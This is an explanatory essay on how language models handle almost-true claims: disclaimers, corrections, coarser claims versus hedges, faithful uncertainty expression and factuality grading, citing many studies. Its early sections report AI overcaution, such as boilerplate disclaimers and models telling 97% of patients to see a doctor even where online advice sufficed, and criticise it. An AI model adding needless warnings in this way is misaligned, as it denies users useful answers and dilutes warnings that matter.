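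Two smaller studies are less informative. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 medical conversations and found that disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether they would seek a second opinion. But the conversations also differed in accuracy and tone, so the effect of the disclaimers is hard to isolate. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect of a disclaimer's placement among 52 people, a few of whom took disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for a bold one, so these ratings are weak evidence of how much disclaimers influenced them.

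The best evidence that warnings compete with one another comes from doctors and nurses. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than a million reminders shown to 112 clinicians by a record system. For every additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall over the following months, which suggests that volume and repetition reduce acceptance more than age does.

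It is interesting to see what would happen if caveats behaved the same way. Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of acting on a caveat that appears alone, and each extra caveat cuts the chance for all of them by 30%:

| Caveats in the answer | Chance of acting on each | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.60 |

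Under these assumptions, readers act on fewer caveats in total when a fourth is added. The real figures for chatbots are unknown, and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. But the calculation shows how a true caveat that takes only three seconds to read can still do harm.

*Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that needless health warnings can worsen the fears of people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The paper recommends reassurance where the facts justify it, and notes that a user's phrasing often reveals the anxiety. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it identifies a harm beyond the time spent reading the warnings.

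### How to recognize a useless caveat

A useless caveat usually has these features:

- It would fit any answer on the subject.
- It names no condition that a reader could check.
- It changes nothing the reader would do.

Compare these pairs:

| Useless | Useful |
|---|---|
| This is general information, not medical advice | Don't take ibuprofen if you have a stomach ulcer |
| Laws vary, so consult a lawyer | In England, a contract to sell land has to be in writing |
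| Always test code before using it | This fails if the list is empty |

"See a doctor" is a borderline case because it does recommend an action. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues submitted 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the answers suggested seeing a professional (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). The models used more urgent language for more urgent cases. But two raters had judged that online advice was enough as a first step for 77 of the questions, and three of the four models still mostly told those patients to see a doctor. Telling nearly everyone to see a doctor can't help people decide whether they need an appointment, but stating a condition can, as in "See a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week."

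A general disclaimer could still be informative if it appeared mainly on risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* looked for this pattern across ten invented eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1 showed almost no correlation between how often its answers contained a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting it is a good idea, but the experiments give little reason to think that a fixed sentence in every answer protects anyone. New users who believe that doctors check a chatbot's answers do need to be corrected, but the chatbot can do this once, outside the answers. Some answers, such as one to "What is a mortgage?", need no disclaimer at all. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people looking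 for information, sensibly gives an answer the point for a prominent and specific disclaimer where the answer stands in for professional judgment, and for no disclaimer where none is warranted.

### When the user's claim is almost true

Sometimes the almost-true claim is in the user's message. The same comparison applies, but correcting the user has bigger drawbacks than adding a caveat to the model's own claim, because it interrupts the conversation and can irritate someone who was speaking loosely. If the claim goes uncorrected, though, the user may take that as agreement.

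The model can correct the claim, use the right version without comment, or let it pass:

| User's message | Best reply |
|---|---|
| Every president has lived in the White House, so which bedroom was Washington's? | Correct it: "Washington never lived there." |
| Every president has lived in the White House, so who lived there longest? | Use the right version: "Of the presidents who lived there, Franklin Roosevelt stayed longest, at just over 12 years." |
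| We're touring the White House, where every president has lived. Where can we have lunch nearby? | Let it pass, and suggest a restaurant. |

The question about Washington's bedroom has no true answer, so the model has to address the mistake first. In the question about the longest stay, the mistake doesn't affect the answer, and the model can avoid repeating it with a few words. An attentive user may notice the difference without needing an explicit correction. Believing that Washington lived in the White House does no harm to the person who wants lunch.

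When the user is about to act on a mistake, the model should correct it explicitly. If someone writes, "Ibuprofen is safe for everyone, so how much can I give my mother? She has an ulcer," the model should first tell them not to give it to her. If it gave a dose and then briefly mentioned "people without ulcers," the user could easily miss the correction.

Editing needs different treatment. If a user asks a model to polish a speech that includes the claim about presidents, the model should fix the sentence and briefly mention the change, such as "I added 'except Washington', who died before it was ready." If the model leaves the claim alone, it helps to spread it, and if it fixes the claim silently, the user may deliver the line without knowing that it changed. Mentioning the change lets the user reject it, and prepares them in case someone in the audience asks about it.

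The correction has to be accurate too. "Washington couldn't have lived in the White House because it didn't exist yet" is itself almost true but technically false, since he oversaw its construction. "Washington never lived there" is shorter and true.

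## Choosing between a less specific claim and a hedge

Narrowing a generalization, rounding a figure and naming an exception all depend on knowing the facts, and a language model answering from memory often isn't sure of them. Suppose someone asks when Albert Einstein was born, and the model is sure of the year but not the day. To avoid claiming too much, it can give a less specific answer, "in 1879", or hedge the full date, "probably 14 March 1879". The less specific claim is usually better if it still answers the question, but the hedge is better if the reader needs the detail or if no less specific claim is worth making.

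### What each one changes

If the model has the day wrong, "in 1879" is still true, but the hedged date points the reader to the wrong day.

The hedge also doesn't show which part of the claim is doubtful. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example "probably March 10, 1879", where a reader can't tell whether to doubt the day, the month or the year. Moving the hedge next to the doubtful part solves this, as in "In March 1879, probably on the 14th", where only the day is in doubt.

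The right choice depends on what the reader needs. Someone wondering whether Einstein was alive when Charles Darwin died in 1882 needs only the year he was born. A school planning a party on Einstein's birthday can't use "in 1879", but it can easily check "probably 14 March" before sending the invitations.

Some claims have no useful less specific version. A model that is unsure of the day can give the year, and one that is unsure of the town can give the country. But if it is unsure who wrote an anonymous Elizabethan play, "an English playwright" tells the reader almost nothing, while "probably Thomas Kyd" gives them a name to look up. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, has no broader answer to give, so the model has to hedge, abstain or find out.

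### Why people prefer a narrow guess

Research on this choice goes back to *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), which argued that people weigh accuracy against informativeness. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but the listener learns less from it.

In one study, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The researchers told them the correct answer was 159, but 90% still preferred "140 to 150", even though only the wider range was correct.

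To explain this, Yaniv and Foster measured an error against the precision that the speaker had claimed:

normalized error = distance from the true value to the middle of the range ÷ width of the range.

The normalized error of "140 to 150" is 14 ÷ 10, or 1.4. An estimate of "130 to 132" misses by twice as many countries, but its normalized error is 14, ten times as large, because the speaker claimed to know the number so exactly. In their model, people like an estimate more when its normalized error is small and when its range is narrow.

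The result doesn't show that readers are happy with false answers, because the participants knew the true figure and could see that "140 to 150" was close. Someone who gets the same estimate from a chatbot can't tell how close it is, and may take 150 as an upper limit.

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges that were supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the truth. Only 43% of the ranges did contain it. The typical student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The students' ranges weren't significantly wider than those of another group told to answer as if chatting with a friend.

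Listeners can still use the width of a range as a rough guide to the size of the error. In the friendly-chat group, the error was more than ten times the width in only 1.8% of answers. Someone who guesses "the 1920s" may well be off by a decade or two, but is unlikely to be off by a century.

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people adjust how specific their answers are to balance accuracy and informativeness. But Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know very little often give an answer more precise than their confidence justifies, because one vague enough to be safe would sound empty. They can avoid this if they are allowed to answer "don't know".

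### Finding what several answers share

Language models do something similar. In December 2023, researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT 3.5 when a professor named Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, turned this pattern into a method called DRAG. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and then a model writes the most specific thing the answers have in common. The three dates for Bils become "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the output is "I don't know".

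"1958" would be wrong under an ordinary answer key, so Yona and colleagues also built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England all count as accurate, but the coarser answers score lower for informativeness.

In tests on two of Google's PaLM 2 models, the smaller one got 50% of the questions wrong with ordinary answering. DRAG and several rival methods all cut this to between 35% and 37%. A typical rival method produced "I don't know" for about 20% of questions and a correct coarse answer for 5%, while DRAG produced "I don't know" for 7% and a correct coarse answer for 20%. So a model knows a coarser answer to many of the questions on which it would otherwise abstain.

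The paper's best-known result, an accuracy gain of nearly 20 points, is easy to misread because it compares two ways of scoring the same DRAG answers, with and without credit for less specific ones. Wrong answers fell by about 14 points.

Less specific answers are also easier to guess. A model asked where someone is from can say "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name and often be right, so a correct answer at that level is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct specific one. This matters more to someone testing the model than to someone who only wants to know the country.

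### Editing a long answer claim by claim

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some certain and some doubtful, so a model should decide how to handle each claim separately. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) illustrates this with a mistake by Google's chatbot Bard. In a February 2023 demonstration, Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so almost two decades earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in market value after the demonstration. Saying that the telescope "has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and nearly as interesting.

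In Selective Abstraction, the model splits its draft into atomic claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes less and less specific versions, ending with an empty one. It then keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold and joins the resulting claims into a new text.

Goren and colleagues also measured how much information the edited text kept, by counting how many things fit a description. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the city with the country therefore loses a little over a quarter of the information, while deleting the claim loses all of it.

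The researchers tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, a benchmark of questions that call for long answers. A fact-checking program looked for support for each claim in Wikipedia. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, the share of unsupported claims was 21% lower for the biographies and 13% lower for LongFact than when the researchers deleted doubtful claims. It was only 7 to 8% lower than when the model freely rewrote each doubtful claim, which is a simpler method. Telling a model to reword doubtful claims may therefore give much of the benefit without the series of versions.

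Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, tested a similar method on a larger scale. Its steps are:

1. A model writes a draft, which the system splits into claims.
2. The system writes one coarser version of each claim.
3. A scorer estimates how well the evidence supports each version.
4. The system keeps the original claim if its score passes a threshold, uses the coarser version if only that one passes its own threshold, and otherwise leaves the claim out.

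The researchers chose the thresholds using separate questions so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 10% of published claims would be unsupported. They then ran the system on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions. The answers contained 11,705 claims. "Support precision" in the table is the share of published claims that the evidence supports.

| Treatment of the draft | Claims published | Support precision | Specificity kept | Score |
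|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen or delete, tuned thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers is a bad idea because it discards more than a third of the claims to remove a few errors. The tuned method is the best of the five, but it is only slightly better than deletion.

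The "specificity kept" column counts a coarse claim as 0.6 of a specific one, which implies that the tuned method coarsened only about 260 claims and left out 620. The draft had about 900 unsupported claims. Even a perfect selector could have fixed only about 250 of them by coarsening, because the coarser versions of the rest were also unsupported. With the fixed thresholds, the system coarsened about 2,100 claims, more than half of which must have been supported already.

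### Working out which version to give

For the score in the last column, a supported specific claim earns 1 point, a supported coarse claim earns 0.6, and an omitted claim earns nothing. Any unsupported claim loses 1 point.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right that diplomats signed a treaty "in Geneva in 1954", and a 95% chance of being right that they signed it "in Geneva". The expected scores are:

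- specific claim: 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 1 = 0.40
- coarse claim: 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.52
- no claim: 0

So the model should leave out the year. Under this rule, the specific claim is better only if it is more than 0.8 times as likely to be right as the less specific one, which here means more than 76% likely.

The answer depends heavily on the value of a coarse claim, which the researchers set at 0.6 in every experiment. If it were less than about 0.47, the model should include the year. A student who needs the date of the treaty gets almost nothing from "in Geneva", while someone who asked where the talks took place loses nothing. It would be better to set the value according to what the reader asked for.

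The rule also doesn't allow hedges, so the system can't write "in Geneva, probably in 1954." That phrase would give the student a year to check without misleading the other reader.

### Training a model to choose the level

Sampling many answers or editing every claim takes extra time for each question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to give the right level of detail straight away. They asked each model 20 times for the birth and death dates and places of well-known people, and found the most specific answer that at least 16 of the 20 responses supported. If 16 responses agreed on the year but not the day, they trained the model to give the year. If the responses were usable but too few agreed at any level of detail, they trained it to say "I don't know". For other kinds of question, they tested whether the model could pick the right answer over 20 wrong ones at each level of detail.

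They scored a wrong answer as −100, an abstention as 0 and a correct answer as up to 100, depending on how far it narrowed down the possibilities. Under their formula a correct full date earns 100, a year 54 and a decade 36. The results for dates from two of the four models were:

| Model | Method | Correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | Untrained | 38% | −24 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Untrained, dates cut to the year | 75% | 15 |
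| Ministral 3 3B | Trained | 70% | 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Untrained | 50% | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Untrained, dates cut to the year | 83% | 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Trained | 63% | 16 |

Shortening Ministral's dates to just the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75% without training. In many of its wrong answers, only the day or month was wrong. Training gave slightly lower accuracy than this but a much better score, mainly because the trained model could still give a full date when its answers agreed on one.

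Gemma, the largest model, would have done better with the cut. Its training also had a worse side effect: on new kinds of question, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but it often gave a wrong answer where it had previously abstained. Ellinger and Groh compared its answers before and after training, ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. The untrained answer was better in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these the trained model had replaced an abstention with an error. They suggest that requiring 16 matching responses may have been too lenient, but they didn't retrain the models with a stricter limit.

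A model's answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong year 20 times, this training will teach it to state that year with confidence.

Outside dates and places, people don't always agree on which of two answers is less specific. Two annotators gave the same judgment on 68% of 200 pairs of answers, then discussed the rest. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) built an automatic measure of specificity that correctly ordered 89% of pairs when both answers were to the same question. It is fairly easy to see that "California" is less specific than "San Diego", but harder to say whether "a skateboarder" is less specific than "California".

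### Hedging in line with the model's own uncertainty

If the model keeps the specific claim, its hedge should match how unsure it is. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced a way to measure this match, which became the basis of faithful uncertainty. They compare how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. If 12 of 20 repeated answers agree, the model's confidence is about 0.6, so wording that sounds 95% sure leaves a gap of 0.35. Both too much and too little hedging count against the model. The models they tested did poorly on this measure.

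The measure applies to each answer separately because hedging everything is useless. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Model | Wording | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges everything | "I'm not sure, but ..." | 100 | 70 |
| Hedges when unsure | No hedge | 50 | 47 |
| Hedges when unsure | "I'm not sure, but ..." | 50 | 23 |

Readers of the first model learn that it makes mistakes but not which answers contain them, so they have to check all 100 answers or none. Readers of the second can find 27 of the 30 errors by checking only the 50 hedged answers.

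In their 2026 paper on trust in AI, Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is a more realistic aim than eliminating errors. Hedging faithfully only requires a model to detect that it might have answered differently, and that information is inside the model, whereas avoiding every error would require it to know which of its beliefs are true. They compare such a model to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis rather than for knowing everything.

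The comparison with a doctor has a weakness. When a doctor says "I'm sure", patients assume the diagnosis is very likely right. But a faithful model doesn't hedge the errors it is confident about, so readers who treat its answers like a doctor's will trust those errors too much.

A hedge is more useful if it gives the reason for the doubt. If the model says "It depends which Rochester you mean," the user can say which one. If it says "I don't remember the founding date," the user knows to look it up. Yona and colleagues call for research on tracing these different causes of doubt, since a single confidence score can't distinguish them. They also recommend marking the particular date or line of code that is in doubt, so that a long answer doesn't need a hedge in every sentence.

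### How well models know what they know

All of these methods depend on the model having some sense of when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers often measure this by randomly pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the model is more confident in the right one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for realistic factual questions and found that most scores were between 0.70 and 0.85.

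The paper simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and scores 0.71 for self-knowledge. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a score of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of them, and it would need a score of at least 0.95 to withhold less than 5%. The results include old models such as GPT-4, so current models may do better, but the paper found no method close to 0.95 on questions of this kind.

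Less specific claims and hedges face the same limit, but mistakes do less harm than when the model abstains. If a model wrongly doubts a correct date and abstains, the reader gets no date. If it gives only the year, the reader still has the year, and if it hedges, the reader still has the whole date.

If the model can search, looking up the answer is usually better than careful wording, but not every question needs a search. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents used their tools far more than necessary. A model that can detect its own uncertainty could look up Einstein's birthday and skip the search for the capital of France. It could also give less weight to a web page that contradicts an answer it has high confidence in.

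### What readers take "likely" to mean

Even a well-chosen hedge can fail if readers interpret it differently from the writer. In 1951, the office of CIA analyst Sherman Kent said a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase gave him figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

Readers can misjudge a hedge even when it has an official definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, members of the public in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports and generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the intended meaning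 when the sentence also gave the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

A hedge should probably include a number when a decision depends on it, but that number can be too precise. If 14 of 20 sampled answers agree, the best estimate of the model's consistency is 70%. Chance could move that estimate by 20 points either way, so "roughly two in three" is a better description than "70.0%".

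*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the meaning of a hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single one. Readers might take two phrases to mean 70% on average, but if they agree about one and disagree about the other, the first is safer to use. The paper's system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using past results, and picks hedges from a prepared list to match the corrected value. In the paper's tests, the system improved the match between confidence and accuracy by up to 58%.

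The meanings in that list came from language models, which are reasonable but imperfect stand-ins for people. In 2024 Catarina Belém and colleagues found that seven of ten models assigned hedges roughly the same probabilities as people did, but that models were influenced more than people by their own beliefs about the statement. Yeh and colleagues reduced this problem by using statements that nobody could verify, but they haven't shown that human readers would interpret the rewritten answers as intended.

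### Whether hedges change what people do

A hedge on a particular answer can influence what people believe more than a standard warning at the end of an answer, which seems to have little effect. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but ...", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. They relied less on the wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but ..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

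"I'm not sure" is about the speaker, so the reader may look for a better source, while "It's not clear" suggests that nobody knows. A model that has forgotten Einstein's birthday should therefore say "I'm not sure of the day", because historians know it.

Hedging may reduce trust in a model only slightly, even though people rate speakers who give exact figures as more competent. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on facts such as unemployment figures. Mentioning uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range. This is another reason to prefer "between 1.9 and 2.3 million" to "possibly 2.1 million". The range is less specific, and it also shows how large the error might be.

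None of these experiments compared a hedge with a less specific version of the same answer. Readers may make fewer mistakes with "in 1879" than with "probably 10 March 1879", because there is no wrong day for them to copy. But nobody seems to have tested this with people.

### Teaching models to hedge

The easiest approach is a better prompt. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts that describe metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and ask the model to hedge accordingly. Faithfulness, meaning how well the hedges match the model's real confidence, runs from 0 to 1. A model that never hedged would score about 0.5 if its real confidence were spread evenly over the range. The best prompts raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.60 to 0.73. Prompts that asked for hedges without describing metacognition did worse.

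In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers, added hedges that reflected how much the answers varied, and trained the model on the result. They aimed to change how the model words its answers but not which answers it gives.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, went further. Their model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and training rewards scores that match how consistently it makes the claim. The model also predicts how many of its scores will match. Among the answers that are already more faithful than average, those with better predictions count for more. The multiplier is

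2 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If the model predicts that 90% of its scores will match but only 60% do, the multiplier is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Only a very poor prediction lowers the multiplier much. Afterwards, another model turns the scores into phrases such as "probably", so developers can change the style without repeating the training.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on ten sets of questions, using a revised version of the faithfulness score:

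| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama: correct | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompts | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Eikema and colleagues' training | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Training without the predictions | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Training with the predictions | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

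The full method worked much better than the others, although the researchers trained it on only 2,000 questions from one set. The predictions mattered far more for Qwen, which without them ended up slightly less faithful than an untrained model. Both small models also beat GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though those two had *MetaFaith* prompts. Human judges preferred the method's wording to that of Eikema and colleagues' method at least 95% of the time, partly because it repeated phrases less.

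The trained Llama was still wrong more often than it was right, while GPT-5 got 69% of the questions correct, so most users would probably prefer GPT-5's answers. Training with the predictions made Llama's hedges more faithful, but its confidence matched the truth less well than after training without them (a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20, where lower is better). A developer has to decide whether faithfulness or accuracy matters more, and for factual questions readers mostly care about accuracy.

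### Rewriting a paragraph

A writer or a model can choose between the two tools as follows:

1. Look the fact up, if possible.
2. Find the most specific version that isn't in doubt.
3. If that version answers the question, state it without a hedge.
4. If the reader needs more detail, add the best guess and hedge only the doubtful part.
5. If there is no guess worth giving, say so.

Suppose someone wants five sentences about the White House for a school newsletter, and the model can't search. Its 20 trial answers all give 1792 as the year building began, but they differ on the day. Fifteen name Leinster House in Dublin as the inspiration, and five name a French country house. The cost they give ranges from $228,000 to $237,000. All 20 state that British troops burned the building in 1814. When asked directly, the model always answers that George Washington never lived there.

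Each of the first three columns, read downwards, is one version of the paragraph:

| Overstated | Over-hedged | Well judged | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders laid the first stone of the White House on 3 October 1792. | Builders may have laid the first stone of the White House around 1792. | Builders laid the first stone of the White House in 1792. | The trial answers agree on the year but not the day, and the newsletter doesn't need the day. The year needs no hedge. |
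| The architect, James Hoban, copied Leinster House in Dublin. | The architect, possibly James Hoban, might have taken ideas from another building. | The architect, James Hoban, probably modelled it on Leinster House in Dublin. | Only the choice of building is in doubt. "Another building" would lose the interesting part, so a hedge is better than a coarser claim. |
| It cost $234,815 to build. | It perhaps cost something like $234,815 to build. | It cost about $230,000 to build. | The answers agree only roughly. Adding "perhaps" leaves in digits that the model doesn't know. |
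| British troops burned it to the ground in 1814. | British troops reportedly burned it, probably in 1814. | British troops burned it in 1814, but the outer walls survived. | "To the ground" is false. The fire and its date are not in doubt. |
| Every president has lived there. | Presidents have generally lived there, as far as anyone can tell. | Every president except George Washington has lived there. | The model knows the exception, so it should name it. A hedge would suggest that the record is unclear. |

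## Catching near-misses when grading

Every sentence in the overstated paragraph about the White House is close to something true, so a grader in a hurry might pass all five. Grading a long answer properly takes several steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim needs to stand alone.
3. Look for evidence for and against each claim.
4. Give each claim a verdict.
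5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

A near-miss can get through at any of these steps.

### Where the method came from

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this kind of grading in *FACTSCORE*. They asked three models for biographies, had people split the text into short facts, and had other people check each fact against Wikipedia. A model's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. Grading whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58%, but that score doesn't show how accurate current models are.

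Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that finds passages in Wikipedia and asks a model whether each fact is true. When ChatGPT did the checking, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, and it scored its own biographies at 65%, compared with 58% by hand. A method using the smaller LLaMA model scored the same biographies at 59%. It was worse at judging single facts, but its mistakes largely cancelled out because it erred about equally in both directions. An accurate average is therefore poor evidence that a grader catches near-misses.

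In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies. They wrote the LongFact questions and a grader called SAFE, which checks answers with Google searches. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE also rewrites vague references, such as "he", and drops claims that aren't relevant to the question. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of facts, and the researchers judged SAFE correct in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements.

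FActScore doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can score well by writing very little. SAFE's score therefore includes a target number of supported facts. If the target is 40, an answer with 10 facts, all supported, has 100% precision but 25% recall, which gives an F1 score of 40%.

Later that year, Yixiao Song and colleagues argued that SAFE's relevance check also threw out many claims worth verifying. Their grader, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and is designed to keep the details of when and where each one applies.

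### When extraction changes the claim

Suppose an answer says, "In Castile, medieval wives could not own property." This is false, because Castilian wives kept what they had inherited. If the extracted claim is only "Medieval wives could not own property", the grader may find a page about English coverture and accept it. Conversely, if an answer says that wives in England "usually" needed their husbands' consent to make a will, and the extracted claim omits "usually", the grader may mark the answer down for a generalization it didn't make.

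Some claims stay true when a place is left out. If Maud Brewes transferred five shops in London, then she transferred five shops. But a generalization becomes broader when it loses its limits, so careless extraction does the most damage to the claims that are most likely to be near-misses.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, test whether a claim leaves out context that would change its verdict. In their example, a podcast guest called John Smith supports government regulations in an episode about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a grader might find that he opposes regulating AI and reject the claim. They therefore write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts, rather than asking whether the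 claim looks complete.

They used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot to compare several extraction methods, including their own, Claimify:

| Method | Claims that follow from the original text | Checkable details covered | Claims whose verdict changed with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |

VeriScore rarely misstated the text, but it missed nearly half of the checkable details, and a grader can't catch a near-miss in a claim that wasn't extracted. For all three methods, full context changed the verdict on about one claim in eight. Some of these verdicts probably changed because the two searches found different pages.

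Missing context can also lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a text calls Stephen Miller "the architect" of an immigration policy, the extracted claim might be "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a different Miller who designs buildings would support that claim.

Other researchers have found fewer extraction errors when checking by hand. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers and found one factual error and 13 claims that were hard to interpret without the surrounding text. For *VetScore* (2026), a grader of veterinary answers, researchers found problems in 11 of 120 passages, five of which slightly changed the meaning. Correcting them hardly affected the average score. But these figures cover every kind of claim, and most claims don't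 contain a qualifier like "usually" that extraction could drop.

One remedy is to tell the extractor what to keep. The extraction prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) forbids overgeneralizing beyond the text. Another is to restore the context afterwards. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "All taxes must be paid by April 15", which needs the words "In the US". But between 1.7% and 9.6% of the rewrites it examined added too much context, which makes it harder to tell which part of a rejected claim is wrong. Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that splitting claims can make checking more accurate but also introduces errors. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, in *DnDScore*, point out that splitting a claim and restoring its context work against each other.

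A grader can also keep a claim's limits but mark them separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core claim, the population, and two qualifiers, the date and the excluded territory. If only the date is wrong, the sentence gets two points out of three, whereas VeriScore would give it none. In a test on 157 biographies, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human scores than VeriScore's, with an average error of 0.082 compared with 0.090.

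Identifying the faulty part is very useful to whoever has to fix the answer, but the partial credit can be misleading. "In Castile, around 1400, wives could not own property" might also get two points out of three, although it is false about Castile.

### Evidence for most cases isn't evidence for all

When a claim says "all", "every" or "never", the grader should search for exceptions as well as support. For "Every US president has lived in the White House", it could search for "president who never lived in the White House". Many pages describe a president living there, but they can't prove the claim however many there are, because a single exception refutes it, and Washington never lived there.

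*The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a useful label, "undercutter", for evidence that supports a claim only until someone considers the context, a missing condition or a contrary case. The paper's method doesn't solve this problem, but a human grader could use the label.

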